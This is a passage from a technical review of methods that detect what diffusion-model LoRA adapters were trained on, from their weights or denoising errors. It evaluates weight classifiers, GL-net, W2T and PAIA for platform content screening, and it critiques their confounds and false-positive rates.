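On the smallest set, the classifier had 700 training adapters, with 99,648 numbers for each. If none of those numbers depended on whether an adapter was trained on dogs, the correlation between any one of them and the label "dog" would usually fall within about 0.04 of zero. But around 270 of them would show a correlation stronger than 0.11 by chance. The classifier can't distinguish these from numbers that do depend on the photographs, so it learns a rule that fits the training adapters and fails on new ones.

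With more than 30,000 training adapters, the 270 meaningless numbers with the highest correlations by chance would start at only about 0.017, so a real correlation of 0.05 would stand out. PCA helps with small sets for a related reason. A change that many dog adapters share adds up to a large difference along one direction, while accidental differences are spread over thousands of directions, most of which PCA discards.

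Keeping too many components reintroduces accidental differences between adapters. On the 10,000-adapter set, accuracy peaked at roughly 85 percent with 500 components and fell to about 20 percent with 7,500. A collection can't have more meaningful principal components than it has adapters, and the 70 percent of this set used for training contains at most 7,000. Duszenko and Bielak therefore appear to have computed the components on some of the validation or test adapters as well. This leaks no labels, but a platform would have to describe each new upload with components computed beforehand, which is harder.

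Repeated photographs may also explain part of the rise to 93.3 percent. The standard edition of ImageNet has at most 1,300 photographs per concept. The 50,000-adapter set averages about 170 adapters per concept, each with nine or ten photographs, which makes about 1,600 draws per concept. If the photographs came from that edition, most test adapters would share some with adapters in the training set, but such overlap would be uncommon in the 1,000-adapter set. The larger set thus gives the classifier more examples of each class and also more chances to recognise particular photographs. Withholding whole breeds from training would have separated the two effects.

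The 93.2 percent accuracy for whole-adapter statistics is hard to believe. A classifier with five inputs shouldn't need tens of thousands of examples to learn, yet this one went from barely better than guessing to nearly perfect as the training set grew. At all three sizes, its accuracy was within about one point of that of the flattened weights. The mean, standard deviation, minimum and maximum of a whole adapter can also be calculated from the per-vector statistics, which reached only 63.7 percent. An error in the experiment, such as accidentally feeding the classifier the flattened weights, would explain all of this. Duszenko and Bielak conclude instead that five numbers are enough to summarise an adapter. Their code is public, so someone could check for an error, but until then the result is too doubtful to build a screening tool on.

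### One layer and the word in the caption

Duszenko and Bielak also trained a separate classifier on each altered matrix of the 1,000-adapter set. The best one reached 97.0 percent, compared with 15.6 percent for the first classifier, which used all the matrices together. Even the small set evidently contained the information, but the first classifier did not isolate it from so many irrelevant numbers.

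The best matrix for classification was a value matrix in cross-attention, which feeds information from the prompt into the denoiser. Query matrices in cross-attention did nearly as well. In self-attention, which relates positions in the latent to one another without using the prompt, most matrices gave accuracy close to the 10 percent expected from guessing, and a few reached about 60 percent.

This pattern may mean that the classifier was detecting the captions. A value matrix in cross-attention takes the prompt's word vectors as input. A rank-1 adapter adds b(a · x) to the matrix's output for a word vector x, where b is the adapter's column and a is its row. In plain gradient descent, each training step adds multiples of the caption's word vectors to a. Every dog adapter was trained with the same caption, and a car adapter's caption differed from it by one word. The row a would therefore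 move in similar directions in all the dog adapters, and a classifier could learn to recognise the word "dog" without detecting any effect of the photographs.

The class and the caption always vary together, so the experiment can't show which of the two explanations is right. The difference matters a great deal for screening because uploaders choose their own captions. Training a few hundred adapters with the class name replaced by a neutral word would have shown which explanation is right for this collection.

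### The adult-content adapters

To test the method on content that a platform might want to restrict, Duszenko and Bielak trained a separate set of 160 adapters, half on sexually explicit anime and manga images and half on neutral ImageNet concepts. Each adapter had five training images, and the recipe was the same as before. They trained the classifier on 128 of the adapters and tested it on the other 32, again repeating the experiment ten times.

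The dataset was too small for the classifier to learn from the full list of weights, so it was given one layer at a time, and the results here are for the best layer. Using that layer's flattened weights, it reached 98.1 percent accuracy, or about six mistakes in 320 classifications, with 99.4 percent precision, 96.9 percent recall and an AUROC above 0.99. Accuracy was 67.0 percent with twenty principal components, 66.9 percent with whole-adapter statistics and 60.3 percent with statistics of ΔW.

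Choosing the best layer by its evaluation score inflates the result somewhat, but this can't be the main reason the score is so high. If a layer carried no information, the chance of at least 31 correct verdicts out of 32 would be less than one in 100 million, so trying 64 such layers would not produce this score by luck.

A greater concern is that the two groups of adapters differ in more than explicitness. The explicit adapters were trained on drawings and the harmless ones on photographs. The drawings came from a different collection, probably with its own typical resolution, compression and cropping. They presumably showed human figures, while the ImageNet classes that Duszenko and Bielak name are animals, vehicles and produce. If the captions followed the pattern of the main collection, the explicit adapters also shared a class word that no harmless adapter had. A classifier could score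 98 percent by recognising any one of these differences. It would then flag an adapter trained on innocent manga and pass one trained on pornographic photographs.

Duszenko and Bielak's result shows that explicit manga and ImageNet photographs leave different traces in the weights, which is a much weaker claim than that the weights reveal explicit content. The obvious controls would have been harmless manga, photographs of clothed adults, and explicit photographs. Suriyakumar and colleagues found that raw-weight classifiers could often tell apart adapters trained on two different harmless datasets, which suggests that such controls are needed. Duszenko and Bielak call their own dataset a toy dataset.

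### Grouping adapters by artistic style

In an earlier study, *A LoRA is Worth a Thousand Pictures*, Liu, Takikawa and Jacobson (2024) used PCA to find adapters with similar styles. They wanted to help artists and users search the collections on sharing sites. They trained 30 adapters for each of 140 painters and each of 25 architectural styles, using 15 images per adapter. They used 3,360 of the painting adapters for the database.

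Liu and colleagues' captions revealed less about each adapter's category than Duszenko and Bielak's did. Each caption began with a random trigger word unique to the adapter, followed by an automatic description of the picture. Liu and colleagues checked these descriptions and found artists' names in only about 1.6 percent of prompts for 8 of the painters. The descriptions could mention typical subjects, such as boats or saints, but they did not name the category that the method had to recover.

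Each flattened adapter had almost six million numbers. Liu and colleagues used only the 2.8 million or so from the feedforward layers, which process each position in the latent separately. They reduced these to 149 principal components for the paintings and 23 for the buildings, then used a standard clustering algorithm to sort the adapters into as many groups as there were styles. They scored the groups with the adjusted Rand index, which is near 0 for a random grouping and 100 percent for a perfect one. For comparison, they ran the same algorithm on features from six image-recognition networks, averaged over each adapter's original training images. The networks included general-purpose ones such as CLIP and others specialised for artistic style.

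On adapters not used to fit the PCA, the weights scored 96.5 percent for paintings and 99.3 percent for buildings, while the best image features scored 89.0 and 89.1 percent. This is a strong result because the image features were computed from the training pictures, which people who share adapters rarely publish. But the image sets overlapped. Two adapters for the same painter shared 37 percent of their images on average, so some of the grouping could reflect shared pictures.

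The retrieval experiment removed that overlap. Liu and colleagues trained new adapters on images that no database adapter had used, then searched for the database adapters with the most similar weights. With 15 images per adapter, the weights did about as well as image features computed from the original pictures. They did much better than features computed from generated pictures, and someone with a downloaded adapter would normally have only generated pictures to work with. Generating pictures for the painting database also took about 210 hours of GPU time. The weights lost their advantage in one case, when each architectural adapter was trained on only three photographs and Liu and colleagues prompted it with the exact training captions to reproduce them.

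Every new adapter in these tests belonged to a painter or building style already in the database. The method could find other adapters for Hiroshige, but for a painter missing from the database it would return only the closest adapters for other styles. New adapters also drifted away from older ones of the same style when Liu and colleagues described them with components computed beforehand, and they drifted further when the number of training images differed. Correcting the drift improved retrieval by about 5 percent but required extra adapters with known styles, trained with the same number of images as the new ones.

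The most informative layers were almost the reverse of those in Duszenko and Bielak's experiment. Liu and colleagues chose the feedforward layers after a comparison on validation adapters, in which those layers scored 96.5 percent for the painters, self-attention 94.8 percent, the full set of weights 90.2 percent and cross-attention 67.3 percent. They attribute the low cross-attention score to the random trigger words, which gave those layers no consistent word to associate with a style. That supports the suspicion that captions explain much of the 97.0 percent Duszenko and Bielak got from a single cross-attention matrix. The evidence isn't decisive, because style may affect different layers from subject matter, and the adapters in the two experiments also differed in rank and length of training.

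Liu and colleagues also ran a small test on subject matter, with 20 adapters for each of seven ImageNet categories. They replaced the category names in the captions with "object", but the adapters still formed well-separated groups, with cars and trucks closest together along the first two components. So photographs can affect the weights in a recognisable way even when the captions don't name the category, at least when the training recipe is fixed and the categories are as different as penguins and airships.

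### What a fixed recipe leaves untested

Liu and colleagues used one recipe for their main experiments too: Stable Diffusion 1.5, rank 16, 1,760 steps, a learning rate of 0.0005, and changes to the same layers of the U-Net. Because the training settings are the same for every class, the classifiers can't use them to tell the classes apart. But with only a single recipe, neither study shows how the classifiers would perform on adapters made differently.

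A classifier built for a fixed number of weights cannot accept adapters of other sizes. Duszenko and Bielak's list has 99,648 numbers because their adapters have rank 1 and alter a particular set of matrices. At rank 16, the same matrices would give 1,594,368 numbers, too many for a classifier built for the shorter list. Of the public adapters that Africa and colleagues surveyed, 47.4 percent had rank 16, 4.8 percent had rank 2 or below, and 13.1 percent altered only attention layers. Summary statistics over a whole adapter avoid this problem because there are always seven of them, but their values still change with the settings.

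In an initial test of varying the rank, Liu and colleagues added rank-8 and rank-32 adapters for 12 painters to their usual rank-16 ones. When they described the new adapters with the components computed for rank 16, the coordinates shrank to about a fifteenth of their normal size and some groups overlapped. Computing separate components for each rank and then aligning them restored most of the structure, with adjusted Rand scores of 98.8 percent for rank 8 and 89.9 percent for rank 32. A platform could therefore sort uploads by rank first, but it would need enough labelled adapters at every rank it wanted to cover, and they report ranks from 2 to 384 on CivitAI.

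Adapters of the same rank can still differ in learning rate and number of training steps, which both affect how far the weights move from their starting values. On public sites these settings may also vary with the content, so a classifier could learn to judge adapters by the size of their updates. Africa and colleagues later tested summary statistics and an adapted form of PCA on adapters with randomly varied training recipes, and both did worse than the method they proposed.

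The training images were also tidier than those behind many uploads. Each adapter in both studies learned a single concept or style, whereas a user may mix several subjects in one adapter, draw on several artists, or start from a modified base model. Liu and colleagues list mixed authorship and different starting models among their unsolved problems. Duszenko and Bielak plan to add noise, wrong labels and unequal class sizes to their collection.

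## Neural networks that take adapter weights as input

Two adapter files can differ in most of their numbers and still make exactly the same change to the base model. A classifier that reads flattened weights treats them as different adapters and can learn that they are equivalent only from examples. Researchers avoid this problem either by designing a network whose output is the same for all equivalent files or by rewriting every adapter in a standard form before classifying it.

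### One change, many files

The base model uses only the product ΔW = BA. For example, a rank-1 adapter for a 2 by 2 matrix might have B = (2, 0)ᵀ and A = (1, 3). The product has 2 and 6 in its top row and zeros in its bottom row. Doubling B and halving A gives B = (4, 0)ᵀ and A = (0.5, 1.5), which have the same product. The model would generate identical images with either adapter, although three of the four numbers in the file are different.

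At higher ranks, there are many more ways to change B and A without changing their product. For any invertible r by r matrix G, (BG)(G⁻¹A) = BA, because G and its inverse cancel. G can rescale, swap or blend the columns of B, and G⁻¹ makes the opposite change to the rows of A. G is a single number at rank 1 but has 256 entries at rank 16, and each weight matrix that the adapter changes can have its own G. The low rank of Duszenko and Bielak's adapters may be one reason flattened weights worked for them at all.

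Ordinary training produces such differences because LoRA fills A with random numbers at the start. Suppose two people train on the same images in the same order, but the second person's starting A is a rotated version of the first's, QA, where Q is an r by r rotation. Under plain gradient descent, if the first run ends with B and A, the second ends with BQᵀ and QA, which have the same product. The match is not exact with the optimizers most people use, and two real runs rarely start from rotated copies of each other, but the numbers in a file still depend partly on the random starting values.

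This problem can go unnoticed in a labelled set if every adapter starts from the same random A, because numbers in the same position then mean roughly the same thing in every file. That might explain how Liu and colleagues grouped rank-16 adapters so well by their flattened weights. A platform can't assume that adapters uploaded by strangers share the same starting A.

### Networks that give equivalent files the same answer

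Putterman and colleagues designed the first networks for this problem and compared five ways of presenting an adapter to a classifier. Their baseline was the flattened B and A matrices. In another, which they called alignment, they picked one adapter as a template and rotated the matrices of all the others to match it as closely as possible. This removes differences due to rotation but not those due to rescaling, so the two files in the example above would still look different.

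Another version used only the singular values of ΔW, which measure how strongly the update acts along each of its main directions. Equivalent files always have the same singular values, but the directions are lost. The 2 by 2 example has one nonzero singular value, √40, or about 6.3. Reversing the sign of B would negate ΔW without changing that value. Using the full ΔW removes the ambiguity without losing information, but it takes a lot of compute because the full matrices are so large.

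Putterman and colleagues' own design, GL-net, works with a compressed version of ΔW. For each altered matrix, the network learns two further matrices, Φ and Ψ, and computes ΦB and AΨᵀ. If Φ and Ψ have 32 rows each, the product (ΦB)(AΨᵀ) is a 32 by 32 matrix with 1,024 entries, which an ordinary small network can process. Replacing B with BG and A with G⁻¹A doesn't change this product, because G and G⁻¹ cancel. Training adjusts Φ and Ψ so that the 1,024 entries retain information that helps predict the label. GL-net can stack several such layers, but one was often enough.

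The experiments used two sets of adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.4. For one set, Putterman and colleagues trained 3,900 rank-4 adapters, each on 21 photographs of one celebrity from CelebA, a collection of face photographs labelled with 40 attributes. They randomly chose each adapter's learning rate, number of steps, batch size and caption word ("Celebrity", "Person", "thing" or "skd"). The classifiers had to predict the five attributes with the most reliable labels.

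The other set contained 2,046 rank-32 adapters trained on ten dissimilar ImageNet classes. There were two adapters for every possible combination of classes, with one photograph for each class in the combination. The caption and the other settings never changed. The classifiers had to say which of the ten classes each adapter had been trained on. Their accuracy on test adapters was:

| Input to the classifier | Facial attributes | ImageNet classes |
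|---|---|---|
| Flattened B and A | 72.4% | 49.6% |
| B and A after alignment | 87.2% | 87.8% |
| Singular values of ΔW | 77.3% | 65.6% |
| ΔW in full | 89.1% | 88.9% |
| GL-net | 91.3% | 90.4% |

Each ImageNet class was present in about half the adapters, so 49.6 percent is no better than guessing. The 72.4 percent for faces is probably no better than guessing the more common answer for each attribute. The score did not vary between runs, and the classifier's error was as high on its training adapters as on new ones, which suggests that the classifier always gave that answer. The baseline for GL-net's 91.3 percent is therefore about 72 percent rather than 50. Alignment alone achieved most of the improvement over that baseline, so rotations seem to cause most of the difficulty.

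These results are better evidence than Duszenko and Bielak's that information about the training photographs can be read from an adapter's weights, because neither the caption nor the training settings could reveal whether a celebrity had a beard. The results on the ImageNet set also show that a network can recognise several subjects in one adapter, at least when the network was trained on the same ten classes.

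Singular values show that a feature can predict a label without describing the content. They were the best input for predicting how many classes an adapter had been trained on, with 73.1 percent accuracy against 46.8 percent for GL-net. That number also helps in predicting which classes are present. A classifier given only the number, which labeled all ten classes "present" whenever it was above five, would be right about 62 percent of the time, and this accounts for most of the 65.6 percent in the table.

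### Rewriting every adapter in a standard form

Han, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *W2T*, remove the ambiguity before the adapter reaches the network, so the network itself needs no special design. They use the singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes ΔW as a sum of r simple pieces:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ

In each piece, v is a direction in the layer's input, u is the direction in which the output changes in response, and the singular value σ is the strength of the change. Equivalent files give the same pieces, except that u and v can both change sign without affecting their product. A fixed rule for choosing the sign removes this ambiguity. Pieces with exactly equal singular values would still be ambiguous, but these are unlikely in a trained adapter.

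Decomposing the full ΔW is slow, so Han and colleagues work from B and A:

1. Split B into Q_B, whose columns are perpendicular and have length 1, and a small r by r matrix R_B, so that B = Q_B R_B. Split Aᵀ into Q_A and R_A in the same way. This is called a QR decomposition.
2. Multiply the two small matrices to get M = R_B R_Aᵀ, which is also r by r.
3. Compute the SVD of M. Its singular values are those of ΔW, and multiplying its directions by Q_B and Q_A gives the u and v vectors.

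For the first file in the 2 by 2 example, R_B is 2 and R_A is √10, or about 3.162, so M is about 6.325. For the second, R_B is 4 and R_A is about 1.581, so M is also about 6.325. Both files also give Q_B = (1, 0)ᵀ and Q_A = (1, 3)ᵀ/√10, so they are identical after this procedure. In Han and colleagues' timing test, the procedure took 0.78 milliseconds, compared with 73 milliseconds for decomposing ΔW directly.

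W2T then converts each piece into a token, a short list of numbers. Learned projections compress u and v, and σ controls how strongly the result appears in the token. A first transformer processes the tokens from each altered matrix and merges them into a single token, giving more weight to those with larger σ. The network adds information about the matrix's type and its depth in the denoiser. A second transformer combines the results for all the matrices into a single description of the adapter, and a final layer uses this description to predict the attributes.

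Han and colleagues trained 10,177 adapters on CelebA, one for each person, again with 21 images each. They trained another 11,788 on single bird photographs from a collection called CUB, which has 312 attributes. All the adapters had rank 8 and altered only the query and value matrices of Stable Diffusion 1.4, while the learning rate and number of steps varied. Eighty percent of each set was for training, 10 percent for validation and 10 percent for testing. Since each face adapter depicts a different person, nobody in the test adapters appeared in the training adapters. The AUROCs, averaged over five runs, were:

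| Classifier | Faces (40 attributes) | Birds (312 attributes) |
|---|---|---|
| Small network, flattened weights | 0.516 | 0.478 |
| Convolutional network, raw weights | 0.607 | 0.502 |
| Vision transformer, raw weights | 0.491 | 0.504 |
| GL-net | 0.895 | 0.698 |
| W2T | 0.896 | 0.737 |

Most of the raw-weight networks did no better than guessing, even with about 8,000 training adapters. On faces, GL-net and W2T were nearly tied, so removing the ambiguity evidently matters far more than which network does it. Han and colleagues found the same when they replaced W2T's decomposition with flattened B and A matrices, which lowered its scores nearly to those of the raw-weight networks.

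W2T did better than GL-net on birds, but its score of 0.737 is still weak. A single photograph may not show every attribute clearly, and an adapter can fit one picture without separating the bird from its background. Scores were lower still for language-model adapters, each trained on one short text, where W2T's AUROC for predicting the emotions in the text was 0.61. Good results on faces therefore may not carry over to other kinds of content.

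Even on faces, the network ranked adapters fairly well, but its yes-or-no verdicts on rare attributes were often wrong, which the AUROC does not show. Han and colleagues also report F1, which combines precision and recall into one score. It was 75.0 percent when they pooled all the verdicts but only 50.4 percent when they averaged the scores for each attribute, which gives a rare attribute as much weight as a common one. The network reached 99.4 percent accuracy for pale skin, but if few of the people have that label, always answering "no" would score nearly as well. A harmful category would presumably be rare too, so the lower F1 is more relevant to screening.

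### Directions that change the picture

A classifier can score well without relying on the part of the adapter that affects the images. Dravid and colleagues tested for this reliance more directly in *Interpreting the Weight Space of Customized Diffusion Models*. They reduced the flattened weights of their rank-1 adapters for individual people to 1,000 principal components, then trained linear classifiers to predict CelebA attributes. Each classifier's coefficients define a direction in weight space, and moving an adapter's weights along that direction changed the corresponding attribute in the generated images. The classifiers had therefore found weight differences that affect the images.

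In *Adapters as Data*, Grävinghoff, Wehmeyer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a learned description of these adapters works better than the raw weights. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it, on 8,192 of the adapters. The autoencoder divides each adapter's 99,648 weights into 312 tokens and compresses each token from 320 numbers to 256. It needs no labels because it is trained only to reproduce the adapter.

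They then used linear regression to find a direction for each attribute in the compressed description, and measured how well each direction ranked adapters outside the training set. The directions for "male" and "eyeglasses" worked best, "gray hair" was close behind, and "oval face" did much worse. The quality of the edits made by moving along these directions followed roughly the same order. Moving along the baldness direction gradually removed a person's hair, although only 2.5 percent of the adapters in the full collection were labeled bald. But the same method produced comparable edits when applied to the raw weights, so the autoencoder was not needed to find the attributes.

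The autoencoder did make adapters more robust to random changes. When Grävinghoff and colleagues added noise to the raw weights equal to 75 percent of their normal spread, most adapters produced textures instead of faces. When they added the same relative amount of noise to the autoencoder's compressed description, the people remained recognisable. This robustness is useful for creating or editing adapters, but a screener only needs to classify them.

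The ranking scores are also somewhat too high. Dravid and colleagues describe each of their 64,974 adapters as depicting a different person, but Grävinghoff and colleagues count only 9,256 distinct people, with a median of six adapters each. Grävinghoff and colleagues split the adapters at random without keeping each person's adapters together. If a test adapter depicts a person with six adapters, there is about a 37 percent chance that at least one of the other five was among the 5,734 used for training. They acknowledge that this inflates the scores and leave a split by person to future work.

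### Suitability for screening

None of these studies tested a harmful category. Putterman and colleagues suggest detecting harmful fine-tunes as a possible use, but their image experiments cover only celebrities and ImageNet classes. Han and colleagues say that tools like theirs should assist analysis and not serve as final judgements of a model's capability, intent or safety.

The accuracy so far would be too low for automatic screening of uploads. W2T's AUROC for faces was 0.896. If the scores of target and harmless adapters follow bell curves of the same width, a threshold with a 5 percent false positive rate would catch about 55 percent of the target adapters, and one with a 0.1 percent rate would catch only about 10 percent. A real harmful category might be easier to distinguish than the average facial attribute, because the harmless uploads would include landscapes and cars as well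 as other faces, but nobody has measured this with these networks.

The networks also need many labelled adapters. Han and colleagues found that W2T was still improving when its training data grew from 70 to 100 percent of the full set, or from roughly 5,700 to 8,100 face adapters. Putterman and colleagues managed with datasets of 3,900 and 2,046 adapters. A few hundred labelled adapters would be more realistic for a harmful category, and most organisations could not lawfully train any for CSAM. An autoencoder could first learn from the many unlabelled public adapters, which might reduce the number of labelled ones needed, but Grävinghoff and colleagues did not test this.

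Differences in rank are less of an obstacle for these networks than for methods that use flattened weights. Putterman and colleagues trained GL-net on rank-4 face adapters and tested it on ranks from 1 to 32, where it lost little accuracy except at rank 1. W2T's transformers could in principle handle a varying number of tokens, but Han and colleagues tested image adapters only at rank 8. When Grävinghoff and colleagues trained one autoencoder on ranks 1 and 2 together, its reconstructions of rank-1 adapters became about 32 percent worse by a standard measure of image difference. Their method also uses B and A unchanged, so the factorization ambiguity remains, and it is greater at rank 2 than at rank 1.

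Adapters that alter different layers are harder to handle. GL-net learns a separate Φ and Ψ for each altered matrix, and W2T assumes that all adapters alter the same matrices. If an upload leaves some of those matrices unchanged, a screener could enter zeros for them, because ΔW is zero for an unaltered matrix. If the upload alters additional matrices, the network has no input for them and would need retraining on adapters that include those layers. Han and colleagues also exclude files that merge several adapters into one.

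A network trained on adapters for one base model transfers easily only to closely related base models. A W2T network trained on Stable Diffusion 1.4 adapters had an AUROC of 0.892 on adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5, almost the same as the 0.893 of a network trained on 1.5 adapters. Those two versions have matrices of the same sizes in the same places. SDXL and FLUX.1, the base models of most adapters in Africa and colleagues' survey, have different layouts, so a platform would need a separate network and labelled set for each. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) proposes a way to represent the weights of networks with different architectures, which might eventually allow one classifier to work on all of them.

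The test adapters also came from the same image collections as the training adapters. A leave-dataset-out test with a second collection of faces would show how much of the accuracy remains on adapters from a new collection, without requiring any harmful material.

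## Testing for one chosen concept by denoising error

*What Lurks Within?*, by Yuan and colleagues, proposes Prompt-Agnostic Image-Free Auditing (PAIA), which needs no labelled adapters, whereas the classifiers described so far learn from hundreds or thousands of them. The examiner chooses one concept, such as a particular celebrity, and collects about ten pictures of it. PAIA then measures whether fine-tuning made the model better at removing noise from pictures like these.

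PAIA is a form of activation-space screening, but it uses the denoiser's final output, the noise estimate, and not recordings from the inner layers.

Yuan and colleagues do not formally define a concept. It could be as specific as Mickey Mouse or as broad as Disney characters in general, so they use the reference pictures to specify what the examiner is looking for.

### From a reference picture to a score

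The encoder first compresses a reference picture into a latent z₀. The program then adds known noise ε₀ in a single operation, using the same formula as in training, to get the noisy latent zₜ. The base model and the fine-tuned model each estimate the noise in zₜ. Since the program knows the noise it added, it can calculate how wrong each estimate is. Yuan and colleagues call the difference between the two errors the calibrated error:

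calibrated error at step t = average over the reference pictures of [ ‖ε_W′(zₜ, p) − ε₀‖² − ‖ε_W(zₜ, p) − ε₀‖² ]

W′ is the fine-tuned model's weights, W is the base model's weights, and p is the prompt. In an invented example, the base model has an error of 0.20 on a picture of the target concept and the fine-tuned model has an error of 0.14, so the calibrated error is 0.14 − 0.20 = −0.06. On an unrelated picture, the base model's error is 0.20 and the fine-tuned model's is 0.21, so the calibrated error is +0.01. Fine-tuning has made the model better at denoising the target and slightly worse at denoising the unrelated picture.

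The fine-tuned model's error alone would not be enough, because some pictures are easier to denoise than others. An error of 0.14 might mean that the model has learned a face, or only that the picture is mostly clear sky. Subtracting the base model's error removes most of this variation between pictures. Errors also vary with the amount of noise, so Yuan and colleagues divide the difference by the base model's error when they compare steps. In the invented example, this gives −30 percent for the target and +5 percent for the unrelated picture.

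The subtraction also makes PAIA's score closer to a measure of specialization than of capability, although Yuan and colleagues describe their question as whether a model can generate a concept. Stable Diffusion 1.5 can already draw many famous people. If an adapter adds nothing to the base model's ability to draw one of them, the calibrated error stays near zero, even though the adapted model can generate that person's face.

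### Why the prompt matters at some steps and not others

The examiner usually doesn't know which captions the uploader trained with. If an adapter learned a face together with a made-up trigger word, it might denoise images of that face better than the base model only when the prompt includes that word.

The prompt has less influence late in generation, when little noise remains. Yuan and colleagues explain this with the attention weights S, which determine how much each position in the latent takes from each word of the prompt. When the prompt changes, the shift in these weights depends on the matrix diag(S) − SSᵀ. For a prompt of two words with weights of 0.5 and 0.5, the entries of this matrix are 0.25 or −0.25. With weights of 0.99 and 0.01, they are about 0.01 or −0.01. A small change to the prompt therefore barely alters the weights once a position takes almost everything from one word.

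Yuan and colleagues measured both quantities during generation. As the noise decreased, the weight on the marker that opens every prompt rose towards 1, and the matrix shrank towards zero.

Their theorem is less conclusive than these measurements because its upper limit on the prompt's influence never falls to zero. The prompt also supplies the value vectors that attention blends together, and the part of the gradient that comes from them doesn't shrink. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the prompt's influence can still nearly vanish because the text encoder processes words from left to right, so the opening marker has the same vector whatever words follow it. A position that attends almost entirely to that marker receives nearly the same information from any prompt.

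An examiner could therefore test only the late steps, but they are less informative. When Yuan and colleagues supplied the original captions, the calibrated error separated target pictures from unrelated ones best at the early, high-noise steps. The denoiser determines the picture's main structure at those steps, while the late steps mostly refine texture, which many subjects share.

Yuan and colleagues introduce the conditional calibrated error to use both halves of the process. In the late half, the program applies all of the adapter's changes. In the early half, it applies only the changes outside the cross-attention layers, mainly those to self-attention. The prompt still enters through cross-attention, but both models now process it with the base model's cross-attention weights, so much of its effect cancels in the subtraction. Any link the adapter's cross-attention layers learned between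 a trigger word and a subject no longer affects the early scores.

This also helps with a problem in Duszenko and Bielak's experiment, where a classifier may have detected the captions through the cross-attention layers. PAIA can't use changes to those layers in the early half of the steps. But some adapters alter only cross-attention. For them, the modified model is identical to the base model in the early half, so the conditional calibrated error there is exactly zero and only the less informative late steps remain.

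Yuan and colleagues tried removing the adapter's cross-attention changes only in the early half of the denoising process. In most cases, this gave better results than keeping all of the adapter's changes, removing the cross-attention changes throughout, or removing the self-attention changes throughout. When they tested single steps, those in the middle of the process worked best.

When the original captions are unknown, PAIA by default uses an automatic captioning program to describe each reference picture, and this worked almost as well as the original captions. Five random phrases of the kind people often add to prompts, such as "natural lighting", did slightly worse, as did an empty prompt. An examiner could therefore run PAIA without writing any prompt.

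### Deciding whether an error is unusual

The examiner still needs to know how negative a score must be to count as evidence. A single threshold would not suit every adapter, because an adapter trained for longer may change the errors on every picture. PAIA therefore also scores unrelated pictures on the same adapter and checks whether the reference pictures' scores stand out from theirs.

Each picture has one error per tested step, and PAIA compares these lists of errors with an isolation forest. The algorithm repeatedly picks a step at random and splits the pictures at a random error value until each picture is alone. It repeats this process many times, and unusual pictures take fewer splits on average to isolate. If most unrelated pictures score between −0.01 and +0.02, separating one of them from its neighbours takes many splits, while a picture at −0.06 is usually alone after a few.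 PAIA trains the forest on the unrelated pictures only. If the forest classes the reference pictures as outliers, PAIA flags the model as having learned the concept.

An isolation forest flags unusual values in either direction, including a picture that the adapter makes much harder to denoise, even though that suggests the opposite of learning. The unrelated pictures should therefore resemble the reference pictures in everything except the concept. In their controlled test, Yuan and colleagues compared celebrities with other celebrities and cartoon characters with other cartoon characters. For practical use, they suggest rare images that adapters are unlikely to generate. These may be easier to choose, but they make a poorer comparison. An adapter trained on one person's portraits may help the model denoise portraits in general, and then anyone's portrait would stand out among pictures of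 rare objects.

Yuan and colleagues give the number of unrelated pictures as 100 in one place and 200 in another, but they found that more than about 120 made little difference. The choice of algorithm mattered more. Two alternatives, one based on angles between data points and one on nearest neighbours, were 88 to 90 percent accurate, close to the isolation forest's 92. A Gaussian mixture model and a one-class support vector machine were only 53 to 73 percent accurate, because they flagged all of the present concepts but also most of the absent ones.

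### The controlled test

Yuan and colleagues trained adapters on 50 celebrities, with about 20 photographs each, and 10 cartoon characters, with an average of 417 pictures each. They trained on half of the pictures and kept the other half as reference pictures for testing. A model often has lower error on the exact pictures it was trained on, so using new pictures meant that PAIA had to detect a learned face rather than memorised photographs.

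All the adapters modified Stable Diffusion 1.5, had rank 64, and were trained for 50 epochs at a learning rate of 0.0001. Some contained one concept and others two or three. Another set had trigger words unrelated to the subject. Yuan and colleagues report 320 adapters in total, but the groups they describe add up to 240.

The baselines are output-based tests, each combining a way to find a prompt with a way to judge the resulting images. The simplest takes its prompt from an automatic caption of a reference picture. The other two, UnlearnDiff and PEZ, adjust a prompt's words step by step. UnlearnDiff looks for words that reduce the denoising error on the target. PEZ optimises a list of word vectors and repeatedly replaces them with the nearest real words. Yuan and colleagues judged the images with either CLIP or a classifier trained on the celebrities or characters. The table gives accuracy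 on adapters with one concept, and the time to test one celebrity using ten pictures.

| Method | Celebrities | Cartoons | Celebrities, unrelated trigger | Cartoons, unrelated trigger | Seconds per test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caption and classifier | 53% | 79% | 75% | 85% | 75 |
| Caption and CLIP | 57% | 63% | 77% | 55% | 76 |
| UnlearnDiff and classifier | 58% | 60% | 57% | 56% | 2,010 |
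| UnlearnDiff and CLIP | 51% | 44% | 57% | 45% | 1,560 |
| PEZ and classifier | 75% | 77% | 82% | 83% | 1,162 |
| PEZ and CLIP | 59% | 55% | 65% | 53% | 933 |
| PAIA | 92% | 92% | 94% | 92% | 54 or 483 |

PAIA was the most accurate method in every column. It beat the best baseline by 17 percentage points for celebrities and 13 for cartoons. The cartoon results are less certain because they come from only ten adapters, and Yuan and colleagues report 92 percent accuracy and 100 percent recall in their table but 91 and 94 percent in their discussion.

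PAIA's false alarm rate is fairly high, which is hard to see from its accuracy figures. For celebrities, it had 94 percent recall and 90 percent precision. With equal numbers of present and absent concepts, that means it missed 3 of every 50 celebrities who were present and wrongly reported 5 of every 50 who were absent, a false positive rate of 10 percent. For cartoons, the rate works out from the table to about 16 percent. If one adapter in a hundred on a site contained the chosen celebrity, only about one in twelve flags from a test with 94 percent recall and a 10 percent false positive rate would be correct.

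Among the baselines, the captioning method with a classifier found only 6 percent of the celebrities who were present, presumably because a plain description of a photograph rarely produces one specific face. UnlearnDiff with the same classifier found 92 percent of them, but it also wrongly reported about three-quarters of the celebrities who were absent. Yuan and colleagues blame the classifier, which identified 89.2 percent of real photographs correctly but was less reliable on generated ones.

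The base model may also have contributed to these false alarms. If it can already draw a celebrity, a long search may find a prompt that produces that person even with an adapter trained on someone else. That result would correctly show what the model can generate, but it would be scored as an error in the experiment. PAIA's subtraction fits the experiment's labels better, so the comparison somewhat overstates PAIA's advantage for an examiner who only wants to know what a model can generate.

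### Unrelated trigger words

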